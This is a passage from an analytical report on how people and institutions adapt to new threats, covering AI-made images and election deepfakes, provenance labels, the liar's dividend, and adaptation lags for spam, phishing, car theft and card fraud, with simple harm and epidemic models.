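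They have been slow to do so. The survey appeared in a journal of the American Society for Microbiology in 2016, but the society adopted automated screening software only in 2025, according to *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, also from 2025, found problems in 40 percent of papers on one type of brain haemorrhage and reported that publishers had corrected few of them. It cites rates from 6 to more than 25 percent in other samples. These samples are too different to show a trend, but a newspaper photographer who doctored pictures in 2007 was clearly putting his career at greater risk than many scientists who doctor images today.

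AI also undermines the survey's method of looking for duplicated images. Bik's team found fakes because the fakers reused real images, but someone with an image generator can make a new blot for every experiment. If the rate of duplication falls in the coming years, scientists may have become more honest, or the dishonest ones may have started generating their images, and repeating the survey wouldn't show which.

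### Norway's label for retouched bodies

Lawmakers have mostly left the rules on manipulated photographs to the professions, but several countries regulate retouched advertising. Norway's parliament amended its marketing law in 2021, effective July 2022. Advertisers, including people paid to promote products on social media, must put a standard label on images in which they have changed the shape, size or skin of a person's body. The consumer authority can fine those who don't. The stated concern was pressure on young people to look a certain way, which had been growing for years as retouching moved from magazines to phones.

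The law changes what advertisers must disclose but doesn't limit what they can alter. It may discourage retouching if companies dislike the label, but its direct effect on viewers is doubtful. People can still compare themselves with a picture they know is false, and the psychologist Marika Tiggemann and her colleagues, who have repeatedly tested such labels on fashion pictures, have mostly found that they don't make women feel better about their bodies.

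### AI images in elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI fakes to deceive voters on a large scale. Sixteen American states responded early with laws on AI in elections and campaigns, many of which required a disclaimer on synthetic media shortly before a vote, according to PolitiFact. VICE reported that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London had found almost no evidence that AI affected the results of that year's European elections.

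People did use AI a great deal, but often openly. In Indonesia the Golkar party published a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. The video could work as advertising without anyone believing he was alive. The same review of the year by NPR (2024) also includes a gloomier assessment that the general pollution of information had led some people to "give up" on working out what was true.

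Far more political ads used AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the project had found 220, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Part of the increase may reflect more careful searching, but the project considers even its latest figure too low.

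Political consultants have no equivalent of the press photographers' rule. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 69 percent of the 164 AI-assisted ads found by early September did not disclose the use of AI. There is no federal requirement to disclose it. Viewers may miss a notice even when one appears. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a realistic fake video of a candidate with the words "AI-generated" in small type in a corner. Newsrooms reacted much as they had in 1990, by extending the old rule. The Texas Tribune (2026) forbids news photographs created or altered with generative AI, and labels such images when they are the subject of a story.

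Even so, Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won his Senate race in Texas. Election results like his are weak evidence about the effect of any single ad. Four-fifths of the AI ads Wesleyan had counted by September came from Republican candidates or their supporters, but Republicans lost badly that year for many other reasons, and Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. Some ads may have backfired. FiftyPlusOne sees growing evidence of this in *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* and recalls the criticism Andrew Cuomo drew for his AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani in New York.

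A prediction that assumed voters would believe whatever looked real would have been wrong in both elections. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that whether people believe a fake doesn't depend mainly on its technical quality. Voters also consider who is showing them the picture and what they already think of the candidate. These habits are older than AI, so the results don't show that voters adapted to it. Voters may simply have been harder to persuade than people feared.

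### Do warnings and provenance labels help?

One way to prepare audiences is to warn them. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments that tested this. People who had read a general warning were no better at spotting manipulated videos, but were more likely to think the video they had just watched was fake, even when it was real.

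More specific advice can do better. In 2020 Guess, Lerner and colleagues tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news, such as checking the source and the date. The tips reduced belief in false headlines more than belief in genuine ones, so people became somewhat better at telling them apart. The tips probably did better because they gave readers something to check. A good deepfake offers nothing comparable on the screen, and any visible flaw that people learn to look for, such as odd hands, may disappear with the next model.

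People can't yet rely on chatbots to detect fakes either. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, between February and August 2026. Popular chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including some they had made themselves.

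A provenance label avoids the problem of spotting fakes by recording where a picture came from. Under the C2PA standard, it works roughly like the DKIM signature on an email:

1. The camera or AI tool computes a short code from the image, which changes if anyone alters the picture.
2. It writes a record of how the image originated and signs the record and the code with a secret key.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds each change to the record and signs again.
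4. A viewer's software checks the signatures against the makers' public certificates.

The standard's founders, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began work on it in 2021. By the end of 2025, Leica, Sony and Nikon had built it into cameras, Google's newest phone attached a record of origin to every photograph, and OpenAI attached one to its images and videos. Distribution was the weak point. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with a valid record to eight social media platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

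A missing label therefore means very little, because a screenshot or an upload can remove it and most older devices never add one. A valid label can also be wrong. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that its multiple-exposure mode, which combines images as Mumler did, would sign a picture the camera hadn't taken. Provenance is most useful to an organisation that can insist on it, such as a news agency or a court, and much less useful to someone scrolling through videos. Altay and Gilardi (2024) also found that labelling headlines "AI-generated" made people trust them less, whether the headlines were true or false.

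### The liar's dividend

As people learn more about fakes, politicians can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. By September 2026, the experts in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) were as worried about voters doubting real material as about them believing fakes.

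*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured the effect in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, although in two of the experiments some watched the video instead. The politician then either stayed silent or called the story fake in a statement that the researchers had invented. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

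Both versions worked against written reports. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of readers opposed the politician when he stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent when he called the report fake. Calling it fake also earned him more support than apologising. The claims mostly failed against video, though the version that blamed opponents produced a modest gain in one experiment just after the 2022 elections. The same test in early 2021 found no gain. The claims did not generally reduce trust in the media in either format.

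The result for video is reassuring but dated, because the last of these experiments took place in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI video. If participants rejected the politicians' excuse because they thought video was hard to fake, the excuse should work better now that anyone can make a fake video from a sentence of text. The experiments offer a slight hint of this. Between the first and second video tests, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent, though the election could explain the change equally well. Repeating the study today would be much more informative than another survey of whether people are worried.

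A further experiment by the same team found that a fact-check could cancel the politician's gain. Fact-checkers are therefore an important defence, and that defence has weakened. Meta and X still label some AI content, but according to The Express Tribune, both have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. An assessor who measured the liar's dividend with fact-checks in place would now be assuming a defence that many viewers no longer have.

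### Can norms protect evidence?

Habgood-Coote thinks viewers trust recordings because they rely on a whole practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, with norms that people mostly follow and penalties for those who don't. He compares this to reading a thermometer, which means relying on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. Fakes make the practice somewhat less reliable, as misleading edits and false captions already did, but he thinks people who expect deepfakes to destroy trust in recordings misunderstand where that trust comes from. He therefore wants more attention to norms and less to detection software. For example, he suggests making "deepfake" a term of shame, as "fake" became in the 1890s, and removing the profit from deepfake pornography.

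The philosopher Regina Rini argues that deepfakes change the kind of evidence video provides. In her view, video has served as a check on what people tell each other. It can settle a dispute between two witnesses, and people are more honest when they know a recording may exist. Video can do this because viewers don't have to trust whoever recorded it. Once convincing fakes are common, viewers must trust the source, and video becomes another form of testimony. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* adds that even a true belief from a real video may no longer count as knowledge, since the viewer could easily have believed a fake instead.

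Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, takes a position between them. He thinks that videos carry less information when fakes are common, which is a matter of degree but can still be serious. An invented example shows how much the degree matters. Suppose that before seeing any video, the odds that a police officer hit a protester are 1 to 10. If he did, there is a 50 percent chance that a video of it appears. If he didn't, there is a 0.1 percent chance that somebody fakes one. A video then multiplies the odds by 500:

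*1/10 × 500 = 50 to 1, or a 98 percent probability that he did it.*

If fakes become fifty times more common, the chance of a false video rises to 5 percent and the video multiplies the odds by only 10:

*1/10 × 10 = 1 to 1, or 50 percent.*

Now suppose a news agency checks the video first, and its checks stop 95 percent of fakes without blocking any genuine videos. A video that passes multiplies the odds by 200, which brings the probability back to about 95 percent.

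Habgood-Coote is right that the agency's norms can restore most of what the fakes took away. History also supports him, since people wrongly announced the end of photographic evidence in 1869 and again in 1985, when the *Whole Earth Review* printed a doctored picture of flying saucers on its cover. But he contrasts norms with detection too sharply. The *Los Angeles Times* could punish Walski only because somebody spotted the duplicated civilians, and the *Journal of Cell Biology* had to look at the images before it could enforce its guidelines. Part of his case is also out of date. He argued in 2023 that making deepfakes less respectable might make them rare, because realistic ones required skill, large sets of images and a good impersonator, but they no longer require any of these.

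The norms of journalism and science work on identifiable people who could lose their jobs. They do little about anonymous accounts, and campaigns have so far faced no obvious consequences for leaving out a label. Nor do they help a bystander who films a police officer on her phone and has no agency to vouch for the video. Bystanders like her benefited most from the old assumption that a video is proof enough, and they will increasingly need other witnesses, a second recording from another angle or a signed original file before strangers believe them. Many real events will leave enough of this evidence, as the crowd in Detroit did. A single blow in an empty street may not, and for such cases Rini's worry seems justified even if the wider collapse never happens.

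## How long does adaptation take?

How long did people take to adapt to spam? Four years is a defensible answer, and so is twenty-nine. The difference lies in which event starts the clock and which one stops it, so an assessor who uses a past lag to forecast a new one has to name both. Five dates cover most of what an assessor needs:

1. **Arrival.** Somebody first uses the method to cause harm.
2. **Harm at scale.** Ordinary people or firms meet the threat regularly.
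3. **First working countermeasure.** Somebody runs a defence that clearly protects those who have it.
4. **Majority coverage.** More than half of the possible targets have such a defence.
5. **Stable or falling residual harm.** The harm that gets past the defences, together with their cost, stops growing for at least a few years.

They don't always come in this order. In the table, a range means that the evidence supports more than one date.

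| | Spam | Password phishing | Digitally altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1978–1994 | Mid-1990s | 1982–1990 |
| Harm at scale | 1998–2003 | 2003–2007 | 2003 in biology papers; unknown in news |
| First working countermeasure | 1998–2002 | 2006–2014 | 1990–2002 |
| Majority coverage | By 2007 | Late 2000s for browser warnings; not yet for keys and passkeys | 1990s for press rules; still spreading in 2025 for image checks at journals |
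| Stable or falling residual harm | 2005–2007 | 2010–2025, for British online banking | Unknown |

An estimate for spam can start from the computer advertisement of 1978 or from Canter & Siegel's in 1994. The later date is better for most purposes, because the 1978 advertisement was a single message to 400 people and gave nobody a reason to build a filter. From 1994, it took four years to develop a working countermeasure if blocklists count, and eight if only learned filters do. It took eleven to thirteen years for the complaints in Pew's surveys to subside.

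It is hard to say when adaptation to phishing was complete. IT Pro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* reports that British online banking losses rose by 132 percent in 2008, to £52.5 million, mainly because of phishing. In 2010 they fell by 22 percent, although the number of phishing attacks rose by 21 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011). That looks like adaptation, about fifteen years after AOL's first warnings. But UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts online banking losses in 2025 at their lowest since 2011, so they must have risen in between. An assessor could therefore say that adaptation took fifteen years or thirty. Even thirty may be too few, because fraudsters now also trick people into revealing the one-time codes that protect card payments, and the industry counts those losses as card fraud.

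For altered news photographs, the first working countermeasure dates from 1990 if a written rule counts as one, or from 2002 if somebody must also check the pictures. Nobody has counted these photographs well enough to say when their number peaked.

### Who has to act

Adapting within days is realistic only when the defender already has a working system and needs to update it. An email provider, for example, can retrain its filter on this week's spam in days. It needs nobody's permission, and its users' complaints give it a good reason to act. But developing the filter and getting people to use it took years.

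A profession can write a rule in a year or two if its members already agree on the principle. Enforcement is slower because each editor bears the burden of checking published images, while everyone who relies on them benefits. The American Society for Microbiology adopted automated screening 23 years after the *Journal of Cell Biology* made its first checks.

Standards that many parties must adopt can take decades to spread, because early adopters gain little. A bank that published its list of permitted mail servers in 2004 got no protection when receivers ignored the list. Receivers couldn't refuse mail from senders without a list while most honest senders had none. Gmail and Yahoo resolved this problem for bulk senders with rules that came twenty years after the release of Sender ID.

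Even when everyone agrees on a defence, people keep using the equipment they have. If a product lasts 20 years and owners replace a twentieth of the stock each year, a defence built into every new unit takes ten years to reach half the units in use.

Many of these delays start when a firm designs a product with little thought for how people might abuse it. In The Engineer's *Crime fighters*, the criminologist Ken Pease says such designs usually lead to a "crime harvest" and then a retrofitted solution, which tends to be only partial. His oldest example is the Penny Black, the British postage stamp of 1840. Post offices cancelled it in a red ink that people washed off to reuse the stamp, and the Penny Red, with a permanent black cancellation, soon replaced it. Email, with its unchecked return addresses, went through the same cycle far more slowly. The stamp was quicker to fix because the Post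 Office controlled both the stamp and the ink, and nobody expected a stamp to last for years.

Pease wants designers to think about crime before a product launches, which would remove much of the lag in adaptation. The obstacle is that designers seldom bear the losses from the crimes their products make possible.

### Immobilisers and car theft

Car theft is a good test of these explanations, because governments have counted both the thefts and the cars for decades. Thieves used to start a car without its key by connecting the ignition wires. An electronic immobiliser prevents this by blocking the car's electrical circuits unless the right key is present. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, compared its spread with police records of vehicle theft in seven nations:

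| | Required on new cars from | Half of all vehicles fitted by (estimate) | Change in thefts, five years before that | Change in thefts, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1998 | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 1998 | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 1998 | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2001 | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | Never | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
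| Canada | 2007 | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Manufacturers in all seven nations began fitting immobilisers between 1988 and 1992, and it took eight to fourteen years for half the vehicles to have one. The age of the cars accounts for much of the delay. In the Home Office team's model, a fleet with an average age of six and a half years reaches half coverage in the tenth year, and an older fleet takes slightly longer. Thefts rose in some nations and fell in others before half the vehicles had immobilisers, but afterwards they dropped by at least a third in all seven.

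The table makes the pattern look tidier than it is. Vehicle thefts in England and Wales peaked in 1993, when fewer than 5 percent of vehicles had an immobiliser and seven years before most did. Thefts of cars without immobilisers also fell, as did burglary. Morgan and colleagues at the Home Office tentatively credit immobilisers with between a quarter and a half of the total drop in vehicle theft. The date for majority coverage in the United States is also doubtful. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, estimate that only about a third of American cars had one around 2010, four years after the Home Office team thinks half did. If they are right, American thefts also fell well before most cars were protected. Farrell, a criminologist, makes a stronger claim, crediting immobilisers with three decades of falling car theft in the United States.

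Van Ours and Vollaard have better evidence of the immobiliser's effect on theft. They point out that a surge in theft in the early 1990s may have prompted the European law, in which case comparing total thefts before and after it would mislead. But the law covered only new cars, and manufacturers made the immobiliser standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, so they could compare 24 models in the Netherlands with and without it, adjusting for the car's age and the calendar year. An immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by about 72 percent. Thieves partly switched to older cars, whose risk rose by about 26 percent, though this estimate is imprecise.

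This is displacement, in which criminals move to another target when one becomes harder. It reduced the benefit, but the published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser*, still estimates a net reduction in theft of 40 percent. Preventing one theft required fitting immobilisers to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700. In Australia, displacement may have hidden the benefit for years, since thefts rose until 2001 while thieves still had plenty of unprotected cars to choose from. Some of the remaining thieves began breaking into houses or robbing drivers to get the keys, which is worse for the victim than losing a parked car.

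Governments could have shortened the wait. West Germany required steering locks on all cars in 1961, including those already on the road, and thefts fell by 20 percent in three years. Britain and the United States required them only on new cars, and the effect was weaker and slower. Almost nobody voluntarily added an immobiliser to an old car. Western Australia got large numbers of owners to do so only by offering subsidies, and later made it compulsory. Pease's retrofit therefore mostly reached new models, and the cars that had attracted thieves stayed vulnerable until their owners scrapped them.

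Dutch thieves took about ten years to find a way around car immobilisers. Their method, reprogramming the car's electronics, still required preparation and technical knowledge that casual thieves lacked.

### Chip cards and payment fraud

Payment cards wear out or expire within a few years, so a defence built into them spread faster than one built into cars. But the old equipment that read the cards caused trouble for much longer.

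The magnetic stripe on a card contains the same data at every payment, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate, whereas a chip produces a new code each time. British banks introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2006 and asked customers to enter a PIN in shops instead of signing. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* gives the cost as £1–2 billion and suggests why the banks paid it. A few large banks bore most of the losses from copied cards, so they could gain by acting. Losses from online fraud were spread over many merchants, and far less was invested in preventing it.

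The figures for 2004 come from The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005), those for 2008 and 2010 from PYMNTS, and the later ones from UK Finance:

| Losses on British cards | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £169.8m | £47.6m | £16.3m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases (online, phone, post) | £150.8m | £328.4m | £226.9m | £506.4m | £423.5m |
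| All card fraud | £504m | £609.9m | £365.4m | £671.4m | £594.9m |

Counterfeit fraud rose at first, and losses took five years to return to their old level. Communications of the ACM's *EMV*, named after the chip standard, explains that criminals tampered with shop terminals to record the PINs that customers now typed into them. The chips on most cards also held a copy of the magnetic stripe's data. With the PIN and that data, a criminal could make a stripe card and withdraw cash from any machine that still accepted one. Many such machines were abroad, and fraud abroad on British cards almost doubled between 2006 and 2008. UK Finance attributes the long decline since 2008 to chips in Britain and their later spread around the world, so British customers' protection depended partly on shops and banks in other countries.

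The United States is an even clearer example of how coverage alone may not reduce harm. From October 2015, the card networks made a shop bear the loss from a counterfeit chip card if its terminal couldn't read the chip. The share of in-person payments in which both the card and the terminal used chip technology rose from under 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022. Yet the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found no lasting fall in counterfeit fraud on the debit networks of Visa, Mastercard and Discover, where it cost about 9 cents per $100 spent in person in both 2015 and 2021. On the smaller networks that grew out of cash machines, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 to 1.7 cents per $100.

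Criminals can damage the chip on a copied card so that the terminal falls back to the stripe, which bypasses the chip's protection. The chip protects people fully only once banks and shops stop accepting the stripe, and they are reluctant to do that while some honest customers still need it.

Displacement is harder to measure here than with cars. Remote fraud in Britain more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, which Communications of the ACM attributes to criminals moving online. Some surely did, but remote fraud was already the largest category in 2004 and was growing by 24 percent a year as more firms accepted orders by phone and internet. American evidence gives some support to the displacement explanation. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no surge in the remote fraud rate just after chips arrived. She suggests that this was partly because cards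 had stayed easy to copy, so criminals had little need to switch. She also suggests that American firms had already adopted good defences against online fraud by 2015, whereas the countries that introduced chips in the early 2000s had too little online trade to make such tools worthwhile.

How long Britain took to adapt depends on which fraud an assessor measures. Counterfeit losses began a lasting fall in 2009, three years after the chip roll-out. Total losses were higher in 2025 than in 2004, but they rose by less than prices did, and fraud as a share of card spending fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025. The type of harm also changed. The average remote fraud dropped from £300 to £132 over those nine years, but the number of cases more than doubled, so more people now have to report a fraud and replace a card.

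### Problems with the sample

We chose spam, phishing, altered photographs, car theft and card fraud as examples, the last two partly because good records existed. Police and banks count what they already take seriously, so well-documented threats probably received a response sooner than most. Altered news photographs, which nobody counted, may be more typical.

All five cases also concern things that survived, such as email, cards and cars. If spam had destroyed email in 2003, email would have no date for majority coverage, and a study of adaptation could easily leave it out. The newsgroups where Canter & Siegel advertised are a partial example. Spam overran many of them and most of their users eventually left, although better websites would have drawn many users away even without the spam.

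Leaving out unfinished cases causes a similar error. Suppose defenders have countered two threats after ten years each and are still struggling with a third after thirty. The average for the completed cases is ten years, but the average for all three will be at least 16.7 years. Leaving out passkeys and image screening because they have no final date would make adaptation look faster than it is.

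A fall in harm also doesn't prove that a countermeasure caused it. Annual vehicle thefts and burglaries in England and Wales from 1980 to 2013 have a correlation of 0.96, even though immobilisers don't prevent burglaries. Policing, the economy, drug epidemics and an ageing population may all have contributed to both. For most threats, nobody has an equivalent of the Dutch comparison between car models, so the fifth date shows when things improved but not why.

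With so few cases, the differences between kinds of defender are more reliable than any average lag. A clear mechanism explains these differences, and the car and card cases mostly fit it.

### How to tell whether lags are shortening

Recent examples of quick adaptation are poor evidence that lags are shortening, because slow responses to recent threats are still under way and their lags can't be measured yet. For example, every completed response to a threat from 2022 took less than five years, because five years haven't passed.

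A fairer test takes all the known threats that arrived in a given period, including those without a good defence, and measures the share that reached majority coverage within five years. Repeating this for earlier periods would show a trend, provided that each comparison involves the same kind of defender, because quicker filter updates are not evidence that people replace their cars sooner. Flaws in widely used software would suit the test well, because firms often record when they learned of a flaw, when they released a repair and how many machines have installed it. If half the machines now had the repair within ten days, rather than thirty as before, that would be real progress. Releasing the repair earlier would be much weaker evidence of progress if people still installed it as slowly as before.

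Assessors would also have to track how long each defence lasts. Immobilisers kept most Dutch thieves out for about ten years, while some of Hotmail's new techniques failed within a week. If AI halved the time needed to protect most targets but cut the useful life of a defence from ten years to one, people would be less safe.

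## How can human responses be written into a threat model?

An assessor who has estimated the adaptation lag can include it in a threat model's harm calculation. Suppose that AI adds 900 units of harm a year for ten years, where a unit might be $1 million in fraud losses. If defenders don't adapt, the total is 9,000 units. Suppose instead that nothing changes for two years, then a countermeasure starts to spread and halves the yearly harm every two years. The first two years add 1,800 units. Over the other eight, the yearly harm falls smoothly from 900 units to 56 and adds up to about 2,435. The total is about 4,235 units, less than half the estimate without adaptation.

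In general, if the yearly harm is *h*, the lag is *L* years, the halving time is *H* years and the whole period is *T* years, then

*total harm = h × [L + 1.443 × H × (1 − ½^((T − L)/H))]*

The table gives the ten-year total for other lags and halving times:

| | Harm halves every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response starts after 1 year | 2,196 | 3,382 | 5,002 |
| After 2 years | 3,093 | 4,235 | 5,695 |
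| After 4 years | 4,878 | 5,872 | 6,957 |

The halving time matters about as much as the lag. Starting from the two-year case, one more year of lag adds about 830 units, and one more year of halving time adds about 850. An assessor therefore needs to estimate the halving time as well as when the first countermeasure will appear. Spam blocklists, for example, were in use within four years of Canter & Siegel's advertisement, but Gmail and Yahoo did not require bulk senders to authenticate their mail until 2024.

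A countermeasure also imposes a burden of its own, and it rarely removes a harm entirely. If it cannot prevent 100 of the 900 units a year, the total rises from 4,235 to about 4,764. If running it also adds 100 units a year from the third year on, the total is about 5,564. Adaptation still avoids more than a third of the 9,000 units, but the yearly burden never drops below 200, however long people keep adapting.

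The modeller still chooses when the response starts in this model, so the defence is exogenous. To make it endogenous, the modeller can start the response once accumulated harm reaches 1,800 units. At 900 units a year, this takes two years, as before. At 1,800 units a year, it takes one year and the ten-year total is about 6,760 units, so doubling the threat increases the harm only 1.6 times. At 225 units a year, the response starts after eight years and the total is about 2,125 units, compared with 2,250 with no response. A fixed-defender estimate is therefore nearly right for a threat that is too small or too well hidden to provoke a response for years.

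These calculations suit harm that recurs, like fraud. After a single catastrophe, there may be no later years in which a response could help.

### People who react as things get worse

Most people don't wait for a running total to reach a threshold. They become more careful as things get worse and relax as things improve. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, added this behaviour to a standard model of COVID-19. In the standard model, infectious people meet susceptible people at a constant rate. Weitz and colleagues divided that rate by a term that grows with the number of deaths:

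*new infections per day = βSI ÷ [1 + (d ÷ c)²]*

*S* is the share of people who can still catch the disease, and *I* is the share who are infectious. *β* is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if nobody were immune or careful. Daily deaths are *d*, and caution cuts transmission in half when they reach *c*. The exponent, here 2, sets how sharply people react.

In one of their examples, 10 million people face a disease that kills 1 percent of those infected, and each patient at first infects three others. If behaviour never changes, about 94 percent of people catch it in a single wave and about 94,000 die. Now let caution halve transmission at 50 deaths a day. The epidemic stops growing when each patient infects only one other person, which means that

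*3 ÷ [1 + (d ÷ 50)²] = 1, so d ≈ 71.*

Deaths level off near 71 a day, or at most about 26,000 in a year, while most people still haven't had the disease. A fixed-behaviour model instead gives one tall peak and a fast decline, so someone relying on it might think the danger is over once deaths stop rising. It also leaves out the repeated waves that occur because people react late and relax late, as deaths follow infections by weeks. In the simulations, these waves grew larger as the delay lengthened from 7 to 28 days.

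A response driven by harm therefore tends to hold the harm near the level that people will tolerate. In another simulation, from *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), public awareness cut the long-run share of infected people by 73 percent, from 5.8 to 1.6 percent. Some infection persisted because people grew tired of precautions as the disease became rarer. An assessor who assumes a response will halve the harm forever, as in the first calculation above, leaves out such residual harm.

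Fatigue can also set in early. In most of the 17 American states that Weitz and colleagues examined, people began to move around more before deaths peaked. Their first model could not explain this, but a version that included fatigue could. In the version that fitted best, people went out more but made each contact less risky, for example by wearing masks.

### What past data can hide

Ignoring human responses also distorts what an assessor learns from past data. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) fitted models with and without a behavioural response to COVID-19 deaths in 20 American locations between March and July 2020. The models with a response fitted better in at least 18 locations. The models without one underestimated how contagious the virus was, typically by 1.26 infections per patient, and overestimated how many people would eventually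 catch it, typically by about three percentage points of the population.

The two errors have the same cause. The fixed model is fitted to the whole curve with one rate of transmission, including the weeks when people were already staying at home, so the fitted rate is too low for the start of the outbreak and too high for later. Pant and colleagues found the same errors when they repeated the exercise with simulated data, for which they knew the right answers. They also proved that a model in which people respond can never end with more infections than a fixed model that starts with an equally contagious disease.

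Similarly, if banks have been tightening their fraud checks for years, losses may stay flat even though attackers are improving rapidly. An assessor who fits a model that assumes fixed defenses to those losses will underestimate the attackers, and will also underestimate how much losses could rise if the banks stop tightening.

Forecasters have some evidence that modelling the response is worthwhile. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, compared 61 models that had forecast US COVID-19 deaths. They then built a very simple model in which the perceived risk of death continuously changes transmission. Its forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead were about as accurate as those of the best of the other models. However, they designed it after seeing how the pandemic had gone, an advantage the original forecasters lacked.

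The strength of a response is hard to know in advance. Simulations in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* show that modellers can't estimate it reliably before the first wave, even with good data on the disease, because people have not yet reacted enough to affect the numbers. Anyone assessing a new AI capability has the same problem, so they have to base their estimates of response time on older threats with similar defenders, and use wide ranges.

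### Attackers who adapt too

Fraudsters and hackers change their methods on purpose, so a model of them needs counter-adaptation as well. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, let both sides of a cyber conflict develop over time. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but were writing in a personal capacity. They distinguish three kinds of defence by how well each lasts:

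- **Deletion** removes a weakness for good. If a firm revokes a credential or takes a destructive tool away from an AI agent, no attacker can use it afterwards, however capable.
- **Partial prevention** builds up over time, as when a firm hardens one system after another. More capable attackers keep finding new weaknesses, which wears it away.
- **Detection** has to match the attacker's current capability, so the defender pays for it every year and pays more as the attacker improves.

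Replacing passwords with passkeys is a form of deletion, while a spam filter that someone has to keep retraining is detection.

Nagaraj and Lee compare the costs using invented numbers, with future spending discounted at 10 percent a year. If the attacker's capability never grows, keeping up detection costs 5 units in total. If it grows by 5 percent a year, the total is 10, and at 9 percent it is 50. At 10 percent, the yearly cost grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the total is infinite. Deleting the weakness costs 2 units in every case.

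This is a good argument for deletion where it is possible, but a weak one against detection. Nagaraj and Lee caution that the two purchases aren't substitutes, because in their model detection limits repairable harm and deletion prevents irreparable harm. They also leave out growth in the defender's AI capability. If AI made detection cheaper at the same rate as attackers improved, the total cost of detection would stay at 5 units. Many weaknesses also can't be deleted because people need them. For example, a company can stop using passwords, but it still needs someone who can pay its invoices.

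Partial prevention produces a race with a tipping point. With *a* for the attacker's capability and *P* for the stock of prevention, the values in Nagaraj and Lee's illustration give

*yearly change in a = a × (0.5 × e^(−P) − 0.1)*

*yearly change in P = 0.3 − 0.5 × a*

Without any prevention, the attacker's capability, *a*, grows at a rate of 40 percent a year. With enough prevention it shrinks, because too few weaknesses are left to make it worth building. Each year, defenders add 0.3 units of prevention and the attacker destroys 0.5 units for every unit of capability, so defenders lose ground once *a* passes 0.6. If the attacker starts at 0.05 and defenders have nothing in place, defenders who start work within about 2.2 years eventually bring the threat under control, but those who start after three years never catch up.

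In the first calculation, a year's delay added at most a year's harm, but here it can determine whether defenders bring the attacker under control. This also makes an average lag misleading. If lags of one, two and three years are equally likely, the average lag of two years leads to control, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the attacker escapes. The tipping point, however, assumes that defenders keep adding 0.3 units a year however large the losses. They would probably work harder as losses mounted, so this model also treats their response as partly fixed.

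Attackers' reactions can also help the defender. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's calculations, attackers choose how much capability to build, and prevention makes building it less profitable. If prevention halves the danger from a given capability, attackers build half as much, and the harm falls to a quarter. But when botnets made sending spam cheap, spammers made up for better filters by sending more. To predict how attackers will react, an assessor has to know what an attack costs and what the attacker hopes to gain.

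### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

Assessors have also made the opposite error, treating attackers as fixed while letting defences change. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens by risk. Experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose each target and pathogen and acquire the pathogen, and computer models estimated the consequences. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method.

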